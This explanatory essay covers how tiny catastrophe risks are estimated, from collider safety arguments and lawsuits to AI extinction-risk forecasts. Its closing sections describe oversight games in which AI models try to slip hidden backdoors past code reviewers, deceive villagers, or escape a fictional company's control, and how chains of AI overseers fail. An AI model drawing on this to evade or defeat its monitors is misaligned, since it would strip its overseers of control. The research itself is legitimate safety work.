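One conceptual flaw in the reasoning about colliders was an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so their own planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a model of a disaster such as a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose the disaster strikes 100 out of 1,000 inhabited planets, and the inhabitants survive on only one of those 100. Observers then remain on 901 planets, but they can find traces of the disaster on only one. They would conclude that it strikes about one planet in 900, when it really strikes one in ten. If it always killed everybody, no observer would ever find a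 trace of it, however common it was.

In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom applied this reasoning to the colliders in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* They argued that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out even a disaster that typically sterilizes a region of space every thousand years. Nearly every planet would be lifeless, but the few observers in the universe would all live on planets that had, by luck, survived for billions of years.

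The mistake was in the argument about vacuum decay, which Hut and Rees published in 1983. Jaffe and colleagues repeated the mistake in the Brookhaven review, where they described past cosmic-ray collisions as ones "whose effects we would have experienced". But if one of those collisions had destroyed the vacuum here, nobody would have survived to experience it. The flaw went uncorrected for 22 years, including five in which RHIC was running. Ord and colleagues therefore wrote that RHIC had run on the basis of a flawed safety report. That criticism is fair for vacuum decay but less so for strangelets, because people on Earth could have seen the Moon collapse or distant stars explode.

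To repair the argument, Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets. Astronomers have estimated when habitable planets formed, and the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose vacuum decay reaches any given place once every billion years on average. The chance of escaping it then falls by a factor of about 2.7 every billion years. A planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 55 times as likely to last until observers evolved as one that formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Nearly all observers would live on early planets, so it would be very surprising to find oneself on a late one like the Earth.

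Nobody knows how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve, but this does not affect the comparison, because the wait reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor. The calculation gives these limits:

| Confidence | Shortest average time between disasters |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2.5 billion years |
| 99 percent | 1.6 billion years |
| 99.9 percent | 1.1 billion years |

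Black holes and strangelets need a different argument, because they might destroy one planet and leave its neighbors alone. For these, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the fact that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or strange matter. They rounded the overall result to at most one disaster per billion years, with 99.9 percent confidence. Taking from the Brookhaven review that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator, they put the risk from accelerators below

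10⁻⁹ ÷ 10³ = 10⁻¹² per year.

The factor of a thousand is extremely cautious for vacuum decay. Hut and Rees's 10⁴⁷ natural collisions took place over roughly ten billion years, so their yearly rate is more than 10²⁶ times RHIC's. At that ratio, correcting the flaw in the original argument makes the bound for vacuum decay only about ten times weaker, which barely changes the conclusion.

A factor of a thousand is harder to justify for strangelets. Under the most favorable assumptions in the revised Brookhaven review, the Moon would produce about 100 times as many dangerous strangelets per year as RHIC. Under the least favorable assumptions that still give a bound, RHIC would produce about 5,000 times as many as the Moon. The figure of 10⁻¹² is therefore too optimistic if the comparison is with a single body like the Moon.

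Ball (2005), in *Are you confident about that?*, questioned whether such statistics mean anything. He suspected Tegmark and Bostrom of drawing knowledge from ignorance. Critics make the same charge against the "doomsday argument", a prediction of humanity's lifespan from the mere fact that people are alive now. Both calculations depend on the assumption that humans are typical observers, but Tegmark and Bostrom also used evidence about when planets formed, which could have turned out differently. Ball also misreported their upper bound on the risk as an estimate, writing that disasters sterilize a habitable planet every 1.1 billion years.

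### What the LHC would have to show

Ord and colleagues used their formula to work out what people would have to believe to find the LHC acceptable. They imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion people. The total probability of disaster must then be below

1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Even if the risk is zero when the safety argument is sound, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must stay below this figure. They granted, for the sake of argument, that only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below

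1.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 0.15 percent.

The requirement changes in proportion to the limit and to the reliability of the argument. If the limit is the ten deaths that Kent thought most people would tolerate, the requirement is a hundred times stricter.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Highest chance of disaster given a flaw, for 1,000 expected deaths | The same, for 10 expected deaths |
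|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015 percent | 0.00015 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 percent | 0.0015 percent |
| 1 in a million | 15 percent | 0.15 percent |

Ord and colleagues thought it would be "overly bold" to assume a figure below 0.15 percent without a substantial argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, and that experts from outside physics should help estimate the missing quantities.

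Physicists could have offered at least part of such an argument. Giddings and Mangano assumed that gravity becomes strong enough at LHC energies to make black holes, although most physicists thought this somewhat unlikely. A mistake about white dwarfs would not make it more likely. Someone who gives strong gravity a one-in-ten chance need only believe that, if gravity is strong and the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is below 1.5 percent. Many physicists would readily accept that, since most flaws would not make black holes both stable and neutral. With a limit of ten deaths, however, the figure falls to 0.015 percent, and that much confidence is much harder to justify.

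### Pencils, unicorns and guesswork

The most common objection to the formula is that it would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the expected losses cancel out.

Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog were not all satisfied. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), Rob Adams invented the "pencilet", a pencil that turns all matter into pencils if it hits the ground fast enough. He gave the physicists' case against pencilets a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets a one-in-ten chance of being real if it was. The risk is then 10⁻⁵, and Adams announced millions of expected deaths. (With six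 billion people, it is actually 60,000.)

The weak point of this parody is the one-in-ten chance, because the failure of an argument against a made-up particle is no reason to think the particle that likely. Strangelets and microscopic black holes deserve more attention than pencilets because physicists had proposed both for reasons unrelated to any disaster. But Adams showed that the formula can make almost anything look dangerous if someone picks a large enough value for P(*X* | not *A*).

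Ord and colleagues' formula multiplies the chance that an argument is wrong by the chance of disaster if it is wrong. Another reader remarked that if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, publishing a proof that no pink unicorn would impale him would not give him a one-in-10,000 chance of being impaled. This is consistent with the formula, because the chance of impalement is practically zero even if the proof is wrong.

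Others complained that this last quantity is guesswork, and that nobody learns anything by multiplying unknowable numbers. Ord and colleagues agreed that people have very little idea what value to give it, but thought that even crude values could change how people see a tiny reported risk. Anyone who leaves the quantity out and takes a report's one in a billion at face value is in effect setting it to zero. Because the quantity is so uncertain, the formula cannot produce a trustworthy risk estimate for the LHC, and it is more useful for showing which beliefs a decision depends on.

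One commenter on Schneier on Security objected that the LHC papers had received far more scrutiny than the average paper, so it was unfair to apply an average error rate to them. This is a good reason to use a lower rate, but experts had also examined the vacuum decay argument for two decades without noticing the selection effect.

Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is wrong will nearly always raise a risk estimate as low as one in a billion, because almost any other value would be higher. If the estimate is middling, the adjustment is as likely to lower it as to raise it. For an event that scientists call almost certain, the same reasoning lowers the estimate.

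The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues imagined a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value. In their first example, this gives

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported risk. Somebody who doubts their method that strongly should therefore still make most of the correction.

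People can still trust some very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues noted that running a lottery requires calculating probabilities below one in a million. Lottery organizers understand exactly how the numbers are drawn and can check their predictions against many draws, whereas physicists cannot check an estimate of the risk of global catastrophe against repeated trials.

### Independent arguments

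A second argument for safety can reduce the risk from errors in the first. Suppose that two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that either would establish safety if sound. If their flaws are independent, both fail only once in a million cases. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when no argument holds, the risk is one in a million with one argument and one in a billion with two.

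This result holds only if the two arguments fail independently. If both also rely on a shared assumption with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together at least that often, and the risk is about 100 times higher than the figure from multiplication. This was Kent's worry about combining theory with the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC.

Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments in sequence, so that each covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. The arguments about evaporation and loss of charge are not independent, but the connection between them strengthens the case for safety. The white dwarf argument depends on different evidence, including the ages of stars and the makeup of cosmic rays, so it protects better against an unknown error in quantum theory.

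Checking also lowers the chance of error. Ord and colleagues recommended that other people repeat the calculations independently, and endorsed Calogero's idea of red and blue teams. They thought such methods could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. Computers can now help check the mathematics. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) describes how an error in a published particle physics argument was exposed by translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Lean checks only whether conclusions follow from their assumptions, so it would not have detected the omission of lithium-7 from a calculation of Castle Bravo's yield.

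### When the estimate is already 10 percent

Argument error matters most when the reported risk is tiny. Suppose that scientists report a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If a flaw meant certain disaster, the total would be

0.1 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.001 = 0.1009, or 10.09 percent.

If a flaw meant certain safety, the overall risk would be 9.99 percent. The difference is unlikely to affect any decision. With a reported risk of one in a billion, the same range of assumptions gives an overall risk anywhere from just under one in a billion to about one in a thousand.

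An estimate of a 10 percent risk of catastrophe can be badly wrong if the argument for it is weak. If the argument has an even chance of being flawed, the total risk could be anywhere from 5 to 55 percent, depending on how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. Someone who would refuse a 5 percent risk can decide without knowing where in that range the true figure lies.

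## Lawsuits to stop the colliders

Physicists judged the safety of RHIC and the LHC themselves, and no law set a limit on the risk of global catastrophe they could take. A few people who distrusted their judgment asked courts to intervene. No court issued an order against either collider or decided for itself whether the physicists were right.

### Wagner's suits in the United States

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the public argument about RHIC, sued the US Department of Energy in a California federal court in 1999. H. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer, supported the suit with an affidavit that called the supernova argument "wholly faulty", according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. The court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether Hansen was right.

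In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii over the LHC. They claimed that its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole). They asked for an injunction against CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". Even a victory would probably have stopped the LHC only until the agencies finished their study.

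In September 2008, Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, a lawsuit to stop the LHC, concluding that she had no jurisdiction to hear it. The United States had contributed $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and earlier courts had found that even 10 percent did not make a project a major federal action. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council.

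The government had also argued that Wagner and Sancho lacked standing, the right to bring a suit, because the injury they feared was "conjectural or hypothetical". Ruling on that argument would have brought Gillmor closer to ruling on the risk, but she did not need to do so. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and that it belonged in the political process.

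### The European cases

CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity in their courts, and a Swiss court dismissed a suit for that reason. But the treaties also require CERN to offer a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. *The Black Hole Case* reports no sign that anyone had tried this by 2009, and describes it as unlikely to have helped because CERN would control the procedure.

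Other opponents took CERN's member states to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008. The group, which included the German biochemist Otto Rössler, argued that the LHC violated the right to life and asked for an emergency order to stop its launch. The court refused the order three days later, according to Science 2.0. Its short e-mail gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought the danger too remote or saw some legal defect. The refusal covered only the emergency order, and Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* noted that the court had still to decide on the right to life.

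A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometers from CERN, asked the German courts to make the government press CERN to limit the LHC's energy. She wanted it kept to levels that older accelerators had already reached, at least until somebody refuted the warnings with evidence. In the worst case, she said, the Earth had less than five years left. Two administrative courts rejected her case because they thought the danger too improbable. In February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take up her complaint.

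Its decision comes closer than any other in these cases to setting a limit on acceptable risk. The judges wrote that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause an apocalyptic disaster, current science must "practically exclude" that outcome. They gave no number, and they held that everyone must accept the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of present knowledge.

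The judges rejected the woman's case without having to apply this standard, because she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. She relied on a general distrust of physical laws and on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she said nobody had published or worked out. The judges held that she had to explain the cause even though the harm she alleged was the destruction of the Earth. They also refused to choose between disagreeing scientists, writing that this was the government's job and that courts check only whether the government has done it responsibly.

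Requiring a coherent account is a sensible way to dismiss pencilets, but it is less clear how the standard would apply to Plaga's published scenario. The Bundesverfassungsgericht also wrote that if scientists are discussing a way for a catastrophe to happen, or cannot completely exclude it, the state must take precautions or withdraw from the project. Read literally, this could cover much speculative physics. But the judges let the government rely on the majority of scientists, who considered the disaster scenarios refuted. In practice, a strict standard depends on the opinion of experts whose independence the critics had questioned.

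### How a judge might apply the test for an injunction

Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, wrote *The Black Hole Case* partly to work out what a judge should do if such a suit got past the question of jurisdiction. He found that American courts can forbid something merely because it might cause an accident, though they seldom do. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a coal company whose mining might send a landslide onto a railroad. The trial judge had refused to stop the work because a landslide would kill people only if a train happened to be passing. The appeals court reversed his decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this rule allows no risk to human life, so it would also have stopped the trains, which carry some risk themselves.

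To halt an experiment quickly, a plaintiff would ask for a preliminary injunction, which can last for years because it stays in force until the end of a trial. Courts consider how strong the plaintiff's case is and how much harm each side would suffer, and a greater harm can make up for a weaker case. In one version of the test, the plaintiff has to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of harm tips "sharply" in the plaintiff's favor. An injunction against the LHC would leave thousands of people without work and delay important discoveries. The loss of the Earth would be far worse, so the case depends on whether the plaintiff's questions are serious.

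A judge might try to settle this by multiplying the probability of disaster by the loss, as American courts sometimes do in accident cases. Johnson reasoned that if the loss is infinite, even a probability of one in a trillion gives an infinite expected loss, while a probability of zero gives an expected loss of zero. Giddings and Mangano's phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could describe either probability.

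Finite values are not much better. Johnson repeated Posner's calculation for RHIC, but raised the value of its research from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. Posner's loss of $100 million became a gain of $1.1 billion. (Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations. Including it reduces the gain to about $950 million.) He then tried valuing each year of life at $129,000, for six billion people over the five billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth:

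$129,000 × 6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁹ ≈ $3.9 × 10²⁴.

At that price, a total risk of about 10⁻¹⁶ would cancel the $400 million gain that Posner had calculated for RHIC before allowing for disaster. American accident law, however, generally awards nothing for death itself, only for the suffering before it and the losses of surviving relatives, so an instantaneous end of the world would cost nothing. Johnson concluded that a court could not use the calculation to decide the case.

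The judge could not check the physics. A hearing may take place as little as ten days after the defendant receives notice, and John Ellis of CERN seemed to doubt that well-educated physicists from other fields could follow Giddings and Mangano's paper. Judges normally turn to expert witnesses and ask whether the witnesses' theories can be tested and whether other scientists accept those theories. But the only direct test is the experiment that the plaintiff wants to stop, and the scientists whose acceptance counts want to run it.

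Nearly every qualified witness also has a personal stake. *The Black Hole Case* describes the experts as generally afraid either for their livelihoods or for their lives. CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, so a physicist who spoke against the LHC risked offending a large part of the profession. Dissenters also had little to gain, since they would look foolish if the Earth survived and no one would be alive to acknowledge they were right if it didn't.

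Defenders of the LHC reply that physicists live on the Earth too and love their children. Johnson answered that physicists are therefore unlikely to accept a large risk but might still accept a small one that other people would refuse. He cited the Brookhaven reviewers' phrase "comfortable margin of error". But the reviewers had misunderstood their own bound, so the phrase is better evidence that able physicists make mistakes about risk than that they are reckless.

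### Judging the argument from outside

Johnson proposed that judges who cannot assess the physics should examine how the physicists reached their conclusion. Judges are used to deciding whether a witness is reliable, and they can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

A judge could first consider how long the safety argument has lasted. Johnson thought that theories deserve more trust the longer they survive, and that the safety argument about black holes had changed too fast between 1999 and 2008 to rely on. This objection is weaker against the 2008 version, which no longer relied only on black holes evaporating.

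Past mistakes are relevant too, and so is how much of the evidence comes from a single source. Kent had found errors in both main papers on RHIC. Giddings and Mangano cited only one paper, from 2007, for five of the eight white dwarfs that supported the LHC's safety. Johnson pointed out that astronomers did not know anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of a collider, and might have taken more care if they had.

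Institutional interest is the easiest sign for a judge to recognize. According to Posner, all four Brookhaven reviewers either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for their own theories. Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which was planning similar collisions. Johnson compared the LHC's safety review to a drug company asking five of its employees to approve a new drug, based on research by another employee and a scientist about to take up a visiting post there. He thought such a drug approval would be "a scandal of epic proportions". The comparison is a little unfair to CERN, which also got an outside opinion from five physicists, but they too belonged to the profession that wanted the collider.

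Finally, a judge could ask whether people felt free to disagree. In a talk at CERN in August 2008, Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, and reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this to mean that dissent was unwelcome. It was more likely a joke, but questioning under oath might show whether anyone had kept quiet about real doubts.

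These signs help to estimate how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, but not how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed, which is the other quantity in Ord and colleagues' formula. A collider may be harmless even if a biased panel wrote a bad report on its safety.

### The danger of baseless suits

*The Black Hole Case* acknowledges that courts could also be too willing to stop research. If judges stopped every experiment whose safety they could not understand, they would become "marionettes", and anyone with a frightening story could use them to halt research. The judges of the Bundesverfassungsgericht likewise wrote that if they accepted a warning invented for one project, which nobody could check independently, opponents could stop any research they liked. Nuclear physicists disagree constantly, so an experiment that had to wait for them to disprove every theoretical objection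 would never begin.

Johnson's signs are not much protection against this, because new theories, interested experts and embarrassing mistakes are also common in harmless research, and the claim that the world will end always tips the balance of harm. But if courts always decline such cases, no one can legally challenge scientists' agreement about the safety of their own experiments, which Johnson thought unacceptable. He wanted a judge to hear the evidence and decide, though he considered a disaster very unlikely and did not want to shut down the LHC.

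The two approaches would work better together. A court could first require the plaintiff to describe a danger that specialists recognize as possible under some serious theory, and only then look for signs that the reassurances are unreliable. Strangelets and stable black holes would probably pass the first step, but the atto-quasar would not. If the court found such signs, it could order a short delay for an independent review, which would cost much less than an injunction lasting years.

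### Proposals for independent review

Safety reviews had become more open before any of these lawsuits was decided. *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*, a conference abstract, recalls that Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California created an accelerator called the Bevalac in 1974 to study dense nuclear matter. An internal committee considered whether it might produce an abnormal form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and decided that the possibility was remote. After *Physics Today* mentioned this in 1993, the people who wrote the article appeared on the list of the Unabomber, who sent bombs to scientists. Unlike the Bevalac committee, RHIC's reviewers published their report, although the laboratory's director had chosen them. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, also examined the fears about the LHC in *LHC Projekt* before the collider started.

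Kent and Calogero had wanted reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but no such permanent body oversaw the colliders. The US Department of Energy regulates its own laboratories. In the 1990s legislators proposed transferring much of this regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial nuclear power. A commission task force argued that outside regulation would remove an "inherent conflict of interest", though it was also recommending more power for its own agency. The plan stalled, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that the department was still regulating itself in 2016.

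Changes at RHIC prompted another attempt. In 2014 Congress set up a nine-member commission to study whether the national laboratories were worth their cost. Johnson and Michael Baram, a retired law professor, argued in International Business Times that it should also review the danger from RHIC. The original safety report had assumed a ten-year run, and the collider was entering its 15th year. Its next upgrade would raise the collision rate to 20 times that of the original design. Brookhaven also planned a run at low energy, which physicists thought more likely to make strangelets. The additional collisions were a better reason for a new review than the low-energy run, because the Moon's survival puts tighter limits on the risk at low energies.

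When asked about the changes, two Brookhaven physicists pointed out that the collisions so far had caused no trouble. Johnson objected that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed. The commission's report was due in February 2015. A year later, Johnson wrote that Brookhaven had upgraded and extended RHIC without a new safety assessment.

By then Johnson wanted courts to hear suits against agencies over such experiments, and to decide them without deferring to the agency's view of the risk. Existing law makes this difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for money after an injury, but not for an order to prevent one. Johnson thought general provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act could support such a suit, but they do not explicitly provide for one, so judges can easily decline to hear it.

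## Figures proposed for AI

The physicists who reviewed RHIC and the LHC believed that the true risk of disaster was zero or very close to it, but some people who build AI think it has a substantial chance of killing everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent.

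Hubinger's figure is an estimate of the risk, not of how much risk he would accept. The Chinese news site TMTPost reported it as his personal view and added that he considers the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might arise if AI systems repeatedly improved themselves. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes the 10 percent as the risk "without proper safeguards", while Axios gives it as a forecast without that condition. A forecast without the condition should be lower, because it allows for the chance that somebody finds good safeguards.

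### Extinction and vaguer outcomes

News reports often list other well-known estimates beside Hubinger's, although they do not all describe the same event. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he said the estimate covered the next 30 years. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That could mean extinction, or a war or dictatorship that most people survive.

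Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports Amodei's 25 percent as his "P(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity, and gives 10 percent for Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that AI companies put the chance of human extinction at 10, 20, 25 or in some cases 50 percent. He cited Emmett Shear for the highest figure. Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, put the risk between 5 and 50 percent. If Russell's 25 percent is Amodei's, Russell changed the chance of a vague bad outcome into a chance of extinction.

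Losing control of AI is a separate outcome from extinction. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He also told readers that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, but said only that most people "could die" as a result. For example, someone who gives loss of control a 50 percent chance, and extinction a 20 percent chance if control is lost, puts the risk of extinction from loss of control at 10 percent.

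Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase used by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asked what could be similarly bad to human extinction. He is sceptical and thinks more mundane harms are far likelier. He breaks risk down into the probability of a hazard, the value of whatever is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He complains that even the hazard is vague in this debate, because people use "AI" for many different things. He is right that we must decide which event a probability refers to before we can compare it with a limit, though this does not show that the risk is low.

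In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids the problem by counting only extinction. He shows that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

Some of the figures are also conditional. Russell described the companies' estimates as the chance of extinction if they reach their goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every respect. In the same interview, he gave the necessary breakthroughs a 25 percent chance of arriving before the investment bubble bursts. A 10 percent chance of extinction given AGI would then mean a 2.5 percent chance of extinction from this wave of investment. Russell gave the 25 percent figure in January 2026, and it may be too low because AI has advanced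 so much since then.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | over 10 percent | human extinction | next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton (December 2024) | 10 to 20 percent | human extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25 percent | things go "really, really badly" | – |
| Sundar Pichai | 10 percent | catastrophic harm to humanity | – |
| Emmett Shear | 5 to 50 percent | extinction, as Russell reports it | – |
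| Paul Christiano (September 2026) | "meaningful risk" | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" |

### Sceptics and the basis of the numbers

Sceptics seldom give a number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers the probability of losing control negligible. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about extinction from AI. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be.

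These figures are degrees of belief, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because there is no record of past trials from which to calculate them. Russell was asked in pre-trial testimony whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. He answered that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 percent came from, "other than this is his best guess", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

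These doubts also apply to low estimates. An expert who has no way to derive a figure of 10 percent cannot derive one in a billion either, which would take much more evidence to justify.

### Measuring oversight with games

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk instead of guessing. With three of his students, he proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI. The name is a little misleading because the constant is an estimate of the risk, whereas Compton's three in a million was, in Pearl Buck's account, the most risk he would accept.

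Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of successful scalable oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Scalable oversight is the idea that weaker AI systems that people trust could supervise stronger ones that they do not. The researchers had language models play games in which some acted as overseers and others tried to get past them.

In the first of four games, Debate, the overseer reads an argument between two models and decides which of them is right. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one hidden enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a computer program for hidden behavior. In Wargames, the overseer tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates. Each pair of models played Wargames 50 times.

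Engels and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and its opponent a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

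They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed roughly this pattern, so they fitted straight lines, with or without a plateau, to the results of the other games.

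Overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but less in Backdoor Code. The results for the first three games are encouraging, but they do not establish whether an overseer can handle an opponent much more capable than itself.

### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer may not have to face the strongest system directly. It could check a slightly stronger model, which people would then trust to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every link in the chain has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. Three links that each hold with a probability of 80 percent give a total of

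0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51 percent.

Shorter steps make each overseer's task easier, but more steps are then needed, and any of them can fail. The best number of steps depends on the game. If the system being overseen has the advantage even when its general ability only equals the overseer's, a single step is best, because each added step is another chance for oversight to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and the resulting chance of success, for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

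| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 percent | 48.3 percent |
| Mafia | 13.5 percent | 86.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 percent | 90.0 percent |
| Wargames | 9.4 percent | 90.6 percent |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, an overseer that acted at random would almost never win.

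### Tegmark's 90 percent

In May 2025 The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that Tegmark had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The main text of the paper contains no such estimate for superintelligence. The figure probably comes from the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, both about 90 percent. The average failure rate for the four games is 79 percent.

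The games cannot support a figure of 90 percent for superintelligence. The gap of 400 points is only an example, since nobody knows how far a superintelligence would be above its overseers. The success rates generally fall as the gap widens, so the implied risk would be above 90 percent for a larger gap and below it for a smaller one.

The rates also go beyond the match results. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents hardly exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 90 percent failure rate for that game must come from extending the fitted lines to stronger opponents than any that played. Engels and colleagues assumed here that neither side's skill ever levels off, although their own theory says that it eventually does in some games.

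Losing a game is also very different from losing control of a real system. The models in Wargames played roles that the researchers had assigned, and the narrator decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can write an escape story may be unable to carry out the plan. They tested only single steps of oversight and multiplied the results as if each step were independent. In practice, a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail, or a later overseer could catch it. A real developer could also use several kinds of oversight at once.

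Engels and colleagues are more careful in the paper than Tegmark was in the newspaper. They write that the method would estimate the probability of losing control once researchers apply it to more realistic settings. (They call this estimate the overseer's "win probability", but they must mean its chance of losing.) The models they used are old by the standards of late 2026, and repeating the games with newer models would show whether the lines continue as predicted.

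The results are still useful as a warning. A company that planned to rely on a chain of AI overseers would need evidence that the chain almost never fails, and these games don't provide it. They give reason to doubt that the method works, but they don't show that it fails nine times out of ten.

### Repeating the gamble

The Compton constant covers one attempt to control a superintelligent system. If companies make such attempts again and again, and a single failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after a time *t* is

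*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*),

where *p* is the Compton constant and *τ* is the time between attempts.

Engels and colleagues also define a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half:

half-life = *τ* × log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*).

| Compton constant | Chance of control after 10 attempts | Half-life with one attempt a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | one in 10 billion | 0.3 years |
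| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 year |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 6.6 years |
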